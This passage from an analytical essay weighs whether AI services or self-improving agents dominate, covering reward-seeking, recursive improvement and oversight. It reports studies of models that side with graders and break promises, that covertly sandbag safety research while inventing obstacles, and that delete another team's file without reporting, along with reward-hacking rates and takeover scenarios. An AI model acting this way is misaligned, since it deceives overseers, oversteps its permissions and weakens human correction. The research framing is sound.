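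In October, OpenAI released results on a much larger scale. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. Almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

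The two cases don't establish that moderately hard problems need one agent and very hard ones need thousands. Quanta Magazine put the budget for Navier–Stokes at several million dollars, and OpenAI didn't report giving a single agent the same amount for that problem. OpenAI also switched to a better version of the model partway through, so the upgrade may explain some of the success. The October release doesn't show how many of the remaining problems a team would have solved.

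The cases count against the idea that superb work requires dividing a task into small pieces, since hundreds of research results came from agents that each handled a whole problem. They also count against the idea that a large team needs an overseer of the kind Ngo feared, trained over long periods to direct other systems. A fixed program coordinated the work on the Towers of Hanoi, and OpenAI's staff did much of the coordinating for Navier–Stokes. That reassurance may not last, because a company in a hurry would want to automate the kind of decisions the staff made.

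The October results also show that a task can be bounded without being divided. Each agent received one problem, worked for a limited time and returned a paper, so it is a service by Drexler's definition even though it did the whole job itself. If most hard tasks are like this, Drexler doesn't need them to be divisible to get superb results from services. But he then has to answer the other half of Ngo's objection, that a service powerful enough to do the whole job is hard to make safe. The problem is smaller in mathematics than in most fields because a computer can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A plan for a two-year drug programme can't be checked this way, so the client has much more reason to care whether the model behind it has goals of its own.

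## Whether training on many tasks creates goals that persist across them

How far a client can trust the model behind a drug programme depends on what the model learned in training. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on a huge range of tasks, from repairing software to proving theorems. If this training reliably produces goals that persist across tasks, then superb performance requires such goals in practice, even though no one has proved that it must.

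### What a reward does to a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The grader is often another program, such as a set of tests that repaired software has to pass. A standard form of the adjustment is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters, x for the task and y for the attempt. The model gives the attempt a probability π(y | x), and the ∇ term is the direction of change that would raise it. The reward is r, and b is the average reward for attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts to repair a login page pass the tests and score 1, while the others score 0, then b is 0.375. Each passing attempt becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and each failing attempt becomes less likely, with a weight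 of 0.375.

The reward only scales the change to the model. It carries no information about why an attempt succeeded, so very different models can earn the same score. For example, a model rewarded whenever its prediction of liver damage matches the laboratory's records might learn only liver chemistry. It might instead learn to work out what the grader will accept, which is usually the chemically correct answer. Or it might develop the goal of getting more computing power, and predict accurately because accurate models stay in use.

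These models would behave alike until a situation revealed their differences. If one of the laboratory's records was obviously wrong, a model that had only learned chemistry would give the true answer, while one that had learned to please graders would give the recorded answer. A model that had the goal of gaining computing power might give either answer, and people might not notice how it differed from the others until it had a budget to spend.

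Only the desire for computing power is clearly a persistent goal. Pleasing graders could be a *trained habit*, a tendency that appears in situations like those in training, without any aim beyond the task. It could also be a persistent goal, if the model aims for approval in every situation, whatever its instructions.

In section 18 of his report, Drexler argues that people confuse a reinforcement learning system with the agents it produces. Since the finished agent usually works without rewards, it need not value them or know what they are. He accepts that a reward-seeking learner can sometimes serve as a model of a self-modifying agent with a utility function, but doesn't think ordinary training has to produce one. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay from March 2026, gives an extreme case in which a model memorises a good action for every training environment.

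Drexler's distinction is correct, but it leaves open what the agent does learn. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game but learned to run to the right through each level. The agent learned this unintended target without knowing anything about rewards. A language model that has read about AI training can also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it does this.

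Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, though people often confuse them. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a simulated boat that spins in circles to score points. The boat is reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of reward. A coding model, on the other hand, might seek reward without hacking, by deciding not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it. It would work honestly only as long as it expected someone to check.

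### Why varied training might favour one strategy

The *Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes the share of a population that has some trait. It can do the same for attempts at a task. Let z be 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for any other, and let w be the weight that selection gives to an attempt. If selection is the only thing changing the trait, then

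change in the share with the trait = Cov(w, z) / (average w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts, and those attempts earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.5. If selection weights each attempt by its reward, the covariance is 0.032 and the average weight is 0.54, so the share rises by about 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%. Nobody has to reward the model for thinking about its grader. It is enough that the thought goes along with success.

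*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model that is a table of probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the experimenters varied the correlation between quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, as the Price equation predicts. This kind of selection can't spread a trait that never appears. Language models start with many traits it could spread, because their training text is full of people who want approval, money and power.

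Training on many tasks might favour a different trait in each task, or the same trait in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

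For a fixed number of training attempts, each specialised skill gets less practice as the number of kinds of task grows. If 100,000 attempts are split evenly, each specialised skill gets 10,000 attempts when there are ten kinds of task, but only ten when there are 10,000. A model that always works out what the grader will reward practises this on all 100,000 attempts in either case, as long as what it learns about one grader helps with the next.

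*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple model. It sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, s is their average reward and l is the average reward of the rest, the model resembles a standard equation for selection:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

Reward-seeking spreads whenever s is greater than l. Both averages improve with practice, and practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. Reward-seeking can spread because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. In simulations where it had an initial advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as specialised skills, adding environments eventually made it dominant. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took, and the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the slope were −1, for instance,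 reward-seeking that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as many environments.

The essay calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that also thinks about reward. The most important assumption is that thinking about the grader raises a model's reward. It often does when instructions are vague or tests have loopholes. But if the grader reliably rewards good work and nothing else, thinking about it takes time without raising the reward.

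One reader pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This seriously limits the argument, because pressure towards general strategies is also pressure towards logic, careful checking and a good understanding of instructions. "Do what this client asked" is a strategy that works almost everywhere too. The mathematics is a reason to expect training to favour something general, but it doesn't show that this will be a persistent goal.

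Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make the intended motive fit the rewarded behaviour better, for example by telling a model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

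A model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intended will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished these two motives by convincing models that the grader and another party wanted opposite things.

To change the models' beliefs, they trained them further on invented memos, news articles and textbooks, about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. One copy of a model learned that its grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, because a model might have imitated the behaviour without caring who wanted it. The researchers then calculated

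R(grader prefers compact lists, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact lists)

where R is how often the model wrote compact lists. The difference is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, and zero for one that gives the two parties equal weight.

They checked this method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tests. They then applied it to four *checkpoints*, versions saved at successive stages of training, from a run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

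Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents pitted two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints. So the training hadn't simply made the model more inclined to act on whatever it read.

A test of honesty gave a more troubling result. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its coding task.

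| | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended mostly on what the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

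A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't change this much with the model's beliefs, so the late checkpoint was aiming at something that neither users nor developers had assigned, and it did so in many different coding tasks. This comes closer to showing a persistent goal than the purely theoretical arguments do. But a grade normally comes at the end of a task, and nothing in the experiment shows the model preparing for future grades or trying to gain control of the grader. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind would be much more dangerous, because it would have no reason to behave well once approval no longer served that goal.

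The evidence on what training does over time comes from one run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. This was a student's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result may only mean that the documents or settings need more work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-seeker.

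Training that rewards cheating seems to make the problem worse. Redwood Research had trained two openly available models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On the choice between loops and compact lists, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

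Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Models can also be wrong about what will earn a reward. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise that it is in a safety test, where it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. Such a model might lack both the right motive and an accurate idea of what its grader rewards, and a client relying on it would need it to have at least one of these.

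### Preferences that outlast their training

Agents sometimes keep pursuing a target after they are no longer rewarded for it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how agents from more than 100 training sequences behave in more than 250 new environments. The agents learned to pursue objects with particular shapes and colours, and the target often changed partway through training.

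Preferences from early training persisted through later training. An agent that already valued red and then trained with a star as its target came to value red more strongly. It cared much less about the star's shape than an agent that had trained only on stars. The order of the training stages could therefore change what an agent ended up valuing. Most agents ignored most objects, but they ignored fewer after longer and more varied training.

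These are simple persistent goals, since even a new reward, let alone a new instruction, didn't fully remove them. But the agents are very simple, whereas a language model is trained on millions of different instructions, which favours treating the target as something that changes with each request. The experiment shows that training can leave a lasting preference, but not how often this happens in systems trained to follow instructions.

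### A model that held back

A model's lasting values can also change the quality of a service. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

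The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

This is the clearest case of a model's own values altering a task it was asked to do. The values were persistent, since users hadn't set them and their instructions didn't override them. It is less certain that they amounted to a persistent goal. A person who dislikes a job and does it badly has a lasting attitude, but may not be working towards anything. If Astra used an unrelated task to hinder the same research, that would be evidence of a goal, but the reported comparison doesn't test for this.

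Even reluctance could harm the drug programme. A model with doubts about animal testing might plan the animal experiments slightly badly, and the client would see only disappointing results, whereas an open refusal would let the client find another service.

The same model did better than its predecessor on a different test, in which OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. So Astra was less inclined to overstep in pursuit of an assigned goal and more inclined to hold back when it had doubts about the goal, and a single scale of how driven a model is can't describe both changes.

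### How much cheating varies

Models that have all been trained on many tasks cheat at very different rates, which suggests that such training doesn't make reward hacking inevitable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, even though Google released them within a week of each other. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

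Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

That agent was pursuing its assigned goal far too single-mindedly. Most of the cheating probably also comes from an assigned goal combined with a trained habit of taking shortcuts, which doesn't require any goal that lasts beyond the task. The spread of nearly eighty to one suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, but the models also differ in size, age and ability, so the comparison can't show which choices made the difference. A low rate doesn't prove good motives either, because a reward-seeker that suspects a test has a good reason not to cheat in it, as Meinke's example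 of the cautious coding model shows.

### Weak goals and random errors

Other evidence suggests that current models don't pursue even their assigned goals very consistently. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a goal. For example, a model that can measure blocks accurately and stack them, but guesses the measurements when asked to build the tallest possible tower, isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

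*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that one agent coped well when a task required an intermediate goal, or when the experimenters changed the surroundings without making the task harder. But irrelevant things that looked like goals could distract it.

Both studies measure how well a model sticks to a goal that someone else has set. A low score could mean that the model has trouble sticking to any goal, or that it cares about something else, as Astra's poor work on safety research shows. The first explanation probably fits the 2025 models, since a distractible agent would also have trouble pursuing a secret aim.

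Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent deviation from the right answer, and variance is the scatter across tries. If the right answer is 10 and a model answers 7 every time, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it alternates between 7 and 13, its average squared error is still 9, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the model that always answers 7 and 1 for the model that alternates.

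They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, and on software repair, usually with at least 30 tries at each question or task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long tries at the same question. Errors in the longer tries were more incoherent, though accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less coherent on the hardest ones.

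Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This counts against the idea that long tasks automatically make a model pursue a goal single-mindedly. But their measure can only detect goals that cause errors, so it would miss the goal of a model that did every task correctly while waiting for a budget it could use without supervision.

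Clients can also remove random errors much more easily than consistent ones. If a model's error of 0.10 is made up of 0.08 variance and 0.02 bias², averaging eight independent tries cuts the variance to 0.01 but leaves the bias unchanged, so two-thirds of the remaining error is consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers made errors more coherent. Voting, which Meyerson and colleagues used to make a long Towers of Hanoi task reliable, filters out erratic failures but keeps whatever all the copies have in common, including any goal they share.

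### Do wants grow with the length of the task?

Soares predicts that the ability to do long tasks goes along with wanting things. This is true almost by definition if "wanting" includes pursuing an assigned goal. There is little evidence for the stronger prediction that longer tasks lead to more persistent goals.

Højmark and colleagues have the best evidence that an unassigned aim can grow during training, but they tested checkpoints from different stages of training, mostly on short tasks. Their result fits better with Christiano's expectation that the variety of the training would matter more than the length of the tasks. Variety also matters most in the mathematics of selection. The computing needed for 100,000 ten-minute tasks would be enough for only about 100 week-long ones, and if each week-long task involved only one kind of work, a general habit would have fewer chances to beat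 specialised skills.

Length could still matter in two indirect ways. A week-long task usually contains many kinds of work, so it may provide plenty of variety by itself. Long tasks are also harder to grade. A grader can run every test on a small repair, but it can't tell whether a two-year research plan is any good, and may reward one that only looks good. A model can then score higher by thinking about the grader. If the difficulty of grading is the real cause, better grading should weaken the effect of length, whereas Soares's argument gives no reason to expect that.

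An experiment could separate these explanations. Developers would train four copies of one model, each on a different combination of task length (short or long) and variety (few or many kinds), with the same amount of computing and equally reliable graders. They would then give the copies the same conflicts between a grader and a user, and cancel some jobs halfway through to see which copies tried to carry on. If the copies trained on long tasks resisted most, even when those tasks were all of one kind, this would strongly support Soares's account. If the copies trained on many kinds of task resisted most, whatever the tasks' length, Christiano's account would be the better one. If all four copies dropped the job when told to, training on many tasks would have made them skilled at pursuing goals without giving them a lasting goal.

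## Whether research automation removes the reason to build self-improving agents

Training may leave a model with a persistent goal that nobody intended. The classic argument gives people a reason to create one on purpose, because an agent that is always working to become more capable could eventually do anything they asked. The argument has four steps:

1. People want systems that can do every task superbly.
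2. No first version will be that good, so the systems have to keep improving.
3. Improvement is fastest inside a single system that rewrites itself, since each change makes it better at finding the next one.
4. So people should build such a system, and if they don't, a rival will.

Drexler accepts the first two steps and agrees that AI could speed up its own development at an explosive rate, but he objects to the third. In section 1 of his report he quotes Good, who wrote that ultraintelligent machines "could design even better machines". A machine can design a better machine without rewriting itself. Drexler thinks later writers added the assumption that AI development has to speed up through a single agent that transforms itself.

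### Recursive improvement without a self

AI research consists of tasks such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. Drexler says these tasks are only loosely connected and none requires every skill. If AI can take over any given set of human tasks, we should expect it to take over these too, and eventually all of them. Each advance then becomes available to every system that does research, including those looking for the next advance. This is *recursive improvement*, but no system has to change itself, a point Drexler makes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

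A simple calculation shows why the feedback could be so powerful. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time the one before it took. Then n generations take

12 × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) months

Suppose the first generation takes a year to build and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. If q is 0.8, the total time stays under five years, however many generations there are. If q is 1, every generation takes a year. In practice q would rise at some point, because good ideas run out or experiments can't go any faster. For the same values of q, the total is the same whether one agent does all the work or a thousand services share it.

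In Section 11, Drexler adds that a system able to turn itself into a superintelligent agent must already be very good at AI development. In the usual takeover story, it gets this skill first and only later learns enough about the world to seize control. Its developers would also have had weaker versions to learn from. So before anyone could build the dangerous agent, developers could use the same skill to speed up ordinary research, where they can test each component separately. He sees no compelling reason to put the whole process inside an opaque agent instead.

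The argument that research automation removes the reason to build self-improving agents was more convincing when developers trained separate systems for separate jobs. As a foundation model gets better at AI research, it may also get better at planning and hacking, so there may be no period when only its research skill is superhuman. Even so, developers can choose not to turn such a model into a self-improving agent.

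### One cycle of improvement, done both ways

Suppose someone thinks of a training method that uses less computing on examples a model has already mastered. Turning this idea into a better model takes five steps, whoever does them.

| Step | Open development | Self-improving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | One service proposes the method and others look for flaws | The agent proposes a change to its own training |
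| Code | A coding service writes the program and another reviews it | The agent writes the program |
| Experiment | A service trains small models with and without the method, on a fixed budget | The agent trains small copies of itself |
| Evaluation | Separate services compare the results, and staff can check them | The agent judges whether the change would help it reach its goal |
| Next model | A development service trains the model, which takes over the jobs it does best | The agent trains a successor and tries to pass on its goal |

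The two columns contain much the same work, and none of the five steps requires a persistent goal. The coding service needs to pursue the goal of writing a program only until the program works. A budget and a written instruction are enough to start the next cycle. The agent has a persistent goal in place of the instruction, so it begins another cycle without being asked.

This also counts as *self*-improvement mainly because the successor shares the agent's goal. A successor with a new design and new parameters may have little else in common with the agent that trained it, so without the same goal it would be a different system rather than an improved version of the agent.

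The agent has to make sure that every successor keeps its goal, and AI developers don't yet know how to do that reliably with the models they train. An agent that couldn't do it either would have a reason to avoid improvements that might change the goal. Developers using assigned goals can give the next model the same instructions as the last, though they still have to check that it follows them. So a persistent goal could slow improvement, which is the opposite of what the third step of the classic argument needs.

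An unwanted persistent goal would do the most damage in the last two steps, where one model helps to judge and train the next. It could also distort the choice of research. For example, GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed poor work on safety research would matter much more if Astra were doing most of a company's research, because the company would understand Astra's successors less well than it could have.

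### Oversight from outside the loop

In section 24, Drexler argues that competition need not push people out of the research process, even though they are slow, because guidance and monitoring can go on alongside the research without slowing it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching the process so that somebody can step in. *Participation*, however, means doing some of the work inside the loop, which can delay it.

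He also separates basic research from applications. Algorithms and training methods don't affect the world until somebody builds something with them, so basic research can run fast with little intervention. Applications such as a medical adviser do affect people, but human involvement in developing them is part of finding out what people want.

The first distinction works well as long as research isn't too fast. Suppose a cycle takes 30 days and a team needs 10 days to study each new model. If the next cycle waits for the team, it ends after 40 days. If the team studies the model while the next cycle runs, it causes no delay and finishes 20 days before the next model arrives. But if automation cuts the cycle to one day, the eleventh model is ready when the team finishes studying the first. The company then has to slow down, rely on AI to do the monitoring, or accept that people are checking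 models it has already replaced.

Foundation models have also weakened the distinction between research and applications. An algorithm does nothing by itself, but a company can use a new model as a coding agent on its own computers the day training ends. The model is then both a product of research and an application that does research, and it can do harm before any customer uses it.

Some people who run this research now propose slowing it down for the sake of oversight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to one such plan, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Under the plan, each company would adopt limits based partly on its models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone.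 Research would therefore sometimes wait for oversight, the delay Drexler hoped to avoid.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the aim and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's o3 came to side more with its grader. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss changes in a model's aims.

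### Whether an integrated agent would improve faster

Ngo expects unified agents to win eventually because they would be more efficient and have a stronger push to improve themselves, but these two reasons support different conclusions. If splitting research into small jobs loses too much information, a company can give the whole research cycle to one model, with a budget and a deadline. The company would be giving up modular design, but the model wouldn't need a persistent goal and wouldn't be rewriting itself.

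The idea that an agent would work harder at improving itself is closer to the classic argument. An agent that always cared about its own progress might notice, while fixing a data file, that a benchmark had been measuring the wrong thing, whereas a system with a narrow assignment might fix the file and stop. But people can also assign broad goals, such as: "Fix this file, and report anything else that would improve our training." That instruction covers the same discovery and still ends when the work is finished.

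In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo also argues from the only known example of general intelligence, humans, who have open-ended goals as individuals. He thinks AI development may produce something similar because, like evolution, it relies on partly random search with a lot of computing. But human knowledge has built on itself because scientists published results, trained students and built instruments that others used, not because they rewrote their own brains. The human example therefore supports Ngo's view that the members of a research process may have open-ended goals, but it also supports Drexler's view that the process can improve without its members rewriting themselves.

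No one has directly compared a self-improving agent with an open research process, which would require giving both the same starting model, computing power and time. The agent might do better, but until someone makes that comparison, the third step of the classic argument is a guess about efficiency, and people relying on it would be accepting a large risk for an uncertain gain.

### Whether there would be time to prepare

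Drexler expects somebody to build a dangerous general agent anyway, and hopes that services will come first and give everyone else time to prepare. Ngo adds that researchers think of intelligence in terms of individuals with goals, so they may favour agents even if another approach works equally well.

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that people would have time to prepare before general agents arrived. If services can do any task, they can design a general agent. Somebody could order one as soon as the services were good enough, or assemble one from the services themselves, so agents would arrive almost as soon as the services did.

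Shah, giving his understanding of Drexler's view, replied that people would have little reason to build the agent because the services could already do anything it could. Shah himself didn't agree, since he thought unified agents worked better. Dai replied that a chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared would be reason enough. Shah suggested that on Drexler's view the agent wouldn't succeed, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services opposing it.

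This didn't satisfy Dai, who pointed out that Drexler devotes a whole section to defending the world against such agents. If they were no more capable than services, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected a delay because he thought general agents, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah offered another reason to expect a delay. The training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how they could produce a system with unlimited aims.

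Dai's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2019. The models that automate research are already agents with broad competence, and developers train them on longer and longer tasks. Someone could give such a model an open-ended assignment without any further breakthrough, although that wouldn't make the model powerful enough to defeat everyone else.

Faster research also shortens any delay between AI services and dangerous agents. Suppose the agents would take two generations of AI longer to develop. If a generation takes six months, defenders have a year. If research becomes ten times faster, they have about five weeks. They would also have better tools, but would still have to persuade hospitals, banks and governments to install them.

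### When the research process behaves like an agent

A fully automated research process might resemble an agent even if none of its parts does. It proposes changes, tests them, keeps the ones that raise some score and starts again, adjusting to obstacles. It has no natural end point, because there is always a better score to aim for. If it could order more computers whenever they would raise the score, it would acquire resources much as the classic agent would.

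An automated research system would still have an assigned goal, so the company running it could change the score or stop paying for computers. This distinguishes it from a self-improving agent as long as someone has the authority, information and time to intervene. A company that could no longer tell why its models were improving, and expected to go bankrupt if the improvement stopped, might be able to end the process but never be willing to.

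The process could also preserve tendencies that nobody assigned. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) argues that the speed of recursive improvement is a less interesting risk than its potential to carry errors from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation multiplies the strength of some unwanted tendency, such as giving high marks to flattering answers, by g. After ten generations, the tendency is g^10 times its original strength, or about 0.35 times if g is 0.9 and about 2.6 times if g is 1.1.

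Developers can lower g by using fresh human data, independent tests and different models as judges. The danger is greatest when one family of models writes the training tasks, grades the answers and evaluates the result, because all three steps could share the same fault. A goal could persist across generations this way even if no model planned to preserve it.

### Research at Anthropic in 2026

AI already speeds up AI research a good deal. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers examined the performance of released and unreleased models, along with computing, staffing and survey data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth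 in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the research abilities of public models were also getting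 harder to measure.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training computing. If a and c are their usual contributions to yearly growth, and the total doubles while c stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from a to 2a + c. It therefore grows by a factor of

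(2a + c) / a = 2 + c/a

To double the overall pace of AI progress while computing grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of the work, so tripling it without more experiments takes nine times the work. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

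The need for experiments would hold back a self-improving agent too, because even after rewriting itself, it would have to run them on the same kind of computers as everybody else.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation be a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated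 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

The threshold concerns the pace of research, so a company can cross it without any model modifying itself. The acceleration METR measured came from a company where people and models worked together to train one new model after another. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that AI can speed up AI development without a self-improving agent, but it doesn't show that such an agent would have been slower.

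### What the automated researchers are like

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is close to a pure service. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it, language models suggest changes, and ordinary software keeps the versions that score best. One of its improvements cut the training time of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by about 1%. This is recursive improvement on a small scale, directed by a scoring rule that the user wrote.

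In 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Both titles suggest an employee, and the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem fit that description fairly well, because they had assigned goals and worked on a question that the staff had chosen.

Anthropic's models seem to belong in the same group for now, since they speed up research that people still direct. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes elsewhere, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

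Closing the loop would remove the people who take part in each cycle. This would be closer to the classic picture than anything Drexler described in 2019, because a small number of broadly competent agents could have the open-ended assignment of making better agents. Unlike in the classic picture, the assignment would come from the company, which could withdraw it unless training had also left the models with persistent goals.

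### How far the feedback might go

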